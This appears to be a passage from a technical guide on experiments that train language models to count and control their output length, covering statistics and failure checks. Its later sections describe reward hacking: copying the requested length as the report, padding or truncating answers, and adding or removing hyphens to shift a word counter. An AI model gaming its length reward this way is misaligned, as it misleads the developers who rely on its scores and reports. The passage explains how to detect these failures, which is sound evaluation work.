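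With few seeds, the simplest test uses one average score per training run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research that favours Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different spreads, as they did in *PRIOR*. Because a t-test has to estimate the spread from the same few runs, the example needs about ten seeds per arm instead of nine.

Comparing the own-text arm with each of the other five raises the risk of a false positive. A strict correction lowers the accepted risk from 5% to 1% per comparison, which raises the number of seeds needed per arm from nine to 14 before the t-test adjustment. Six arms would then take 84 training runs. To save runs, researchers can first try to confirm the gain over the length reward, and run the other arms only if they succeed.

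Several predictions in the table are that two arms will do equally well, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show this. With nine seeds, the 95% interval around an observed difference of zero extends about 2 points either way. That is precise enough to conclude that other text provides most of the gain from reports if the total gain is 9 points, but not if it is 3.

### Signs that the training has failed

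To find out whether a model repeats the requested length as its report, developers should collect answers that missed their targets by at least 20% and include the request in the counting prompt. They can then fit

report = a × actual length + b × requested length.

A model that counts will have a near 1 and b near 0, while one that copies will have the reverse.

The model may also learn the report's format without learning to give the correct number. In that case, the report loss falls quickly and then levels off, and every report has the right tags around a poor guess. The shuffled-label arm provides a baseline, because a model trained on shuffled labels can learn only the format and the typical numbers. To show that it has learned more than this, a model trained on true counts has to make clearly smaller errors than the baseline.

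The opposite problem is a correct count in the wrong format. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models scored 74.6% on mathematics overall but 92.2% among answers that included the requested final line. Developers should therefore give the share of unreadable reports separately from the counting error.

Reports may become more accurate because the model has started writing text that is easier to count, perhaps using short common words or uniform lists. To detect this, developers can keep a fixed set of texts from before training. If accuracy improves on new answers but not on the fixed set, the new text is probably easier to count. In that case, the length-only model will probably also count the new answers more accurately than it counts its own.

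Padding and truncation can raise the length score while making the text worse. Developers can look for truncation by checking whether more answers end mid-sentence. To look for padding, they can delete the last fifth of each answer and ask a judge whether anything useful is missing. Xiao and colleagues saw signs of padding in some models that received running counts.

Extreme repetition is a related problem. Zhang and colleagues discard answers with repetitive loops before they calculate the advantages. This neither rewards nor penalizes the loops, so developers who copy the method should record how many answers they discard in each arm.

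Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that every repetition measure they tried mainly reflected length, because looping makes a text long, so they instead compared each text's length with the median for the same question across all their models. When the request fixes the length, developers can compare repetition among answers with the same number of words.

A model can also exploit the word counter. LARFT's pattern counts "state-of-the-art" as one word and "state of the art" as four, so a model could adjust its count by adding or removing hyphens. Scoring the answers with a second counter will reveal this if the two counts diverge during training.

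The model's ability to report may fade as the weight on the report loss falls to zero. Developers can check this by using the fixed texts to test versions of the model saved throughout training. If report accuracy peaks midway and then declines while adherence keeps improving, the model no longer needs accurate reports to control length. A probe can check whether its activations still contain the count. If accuracy and adherence decline together, the weight probably fell too soon. A run that keeps a small weight to the end would test this.
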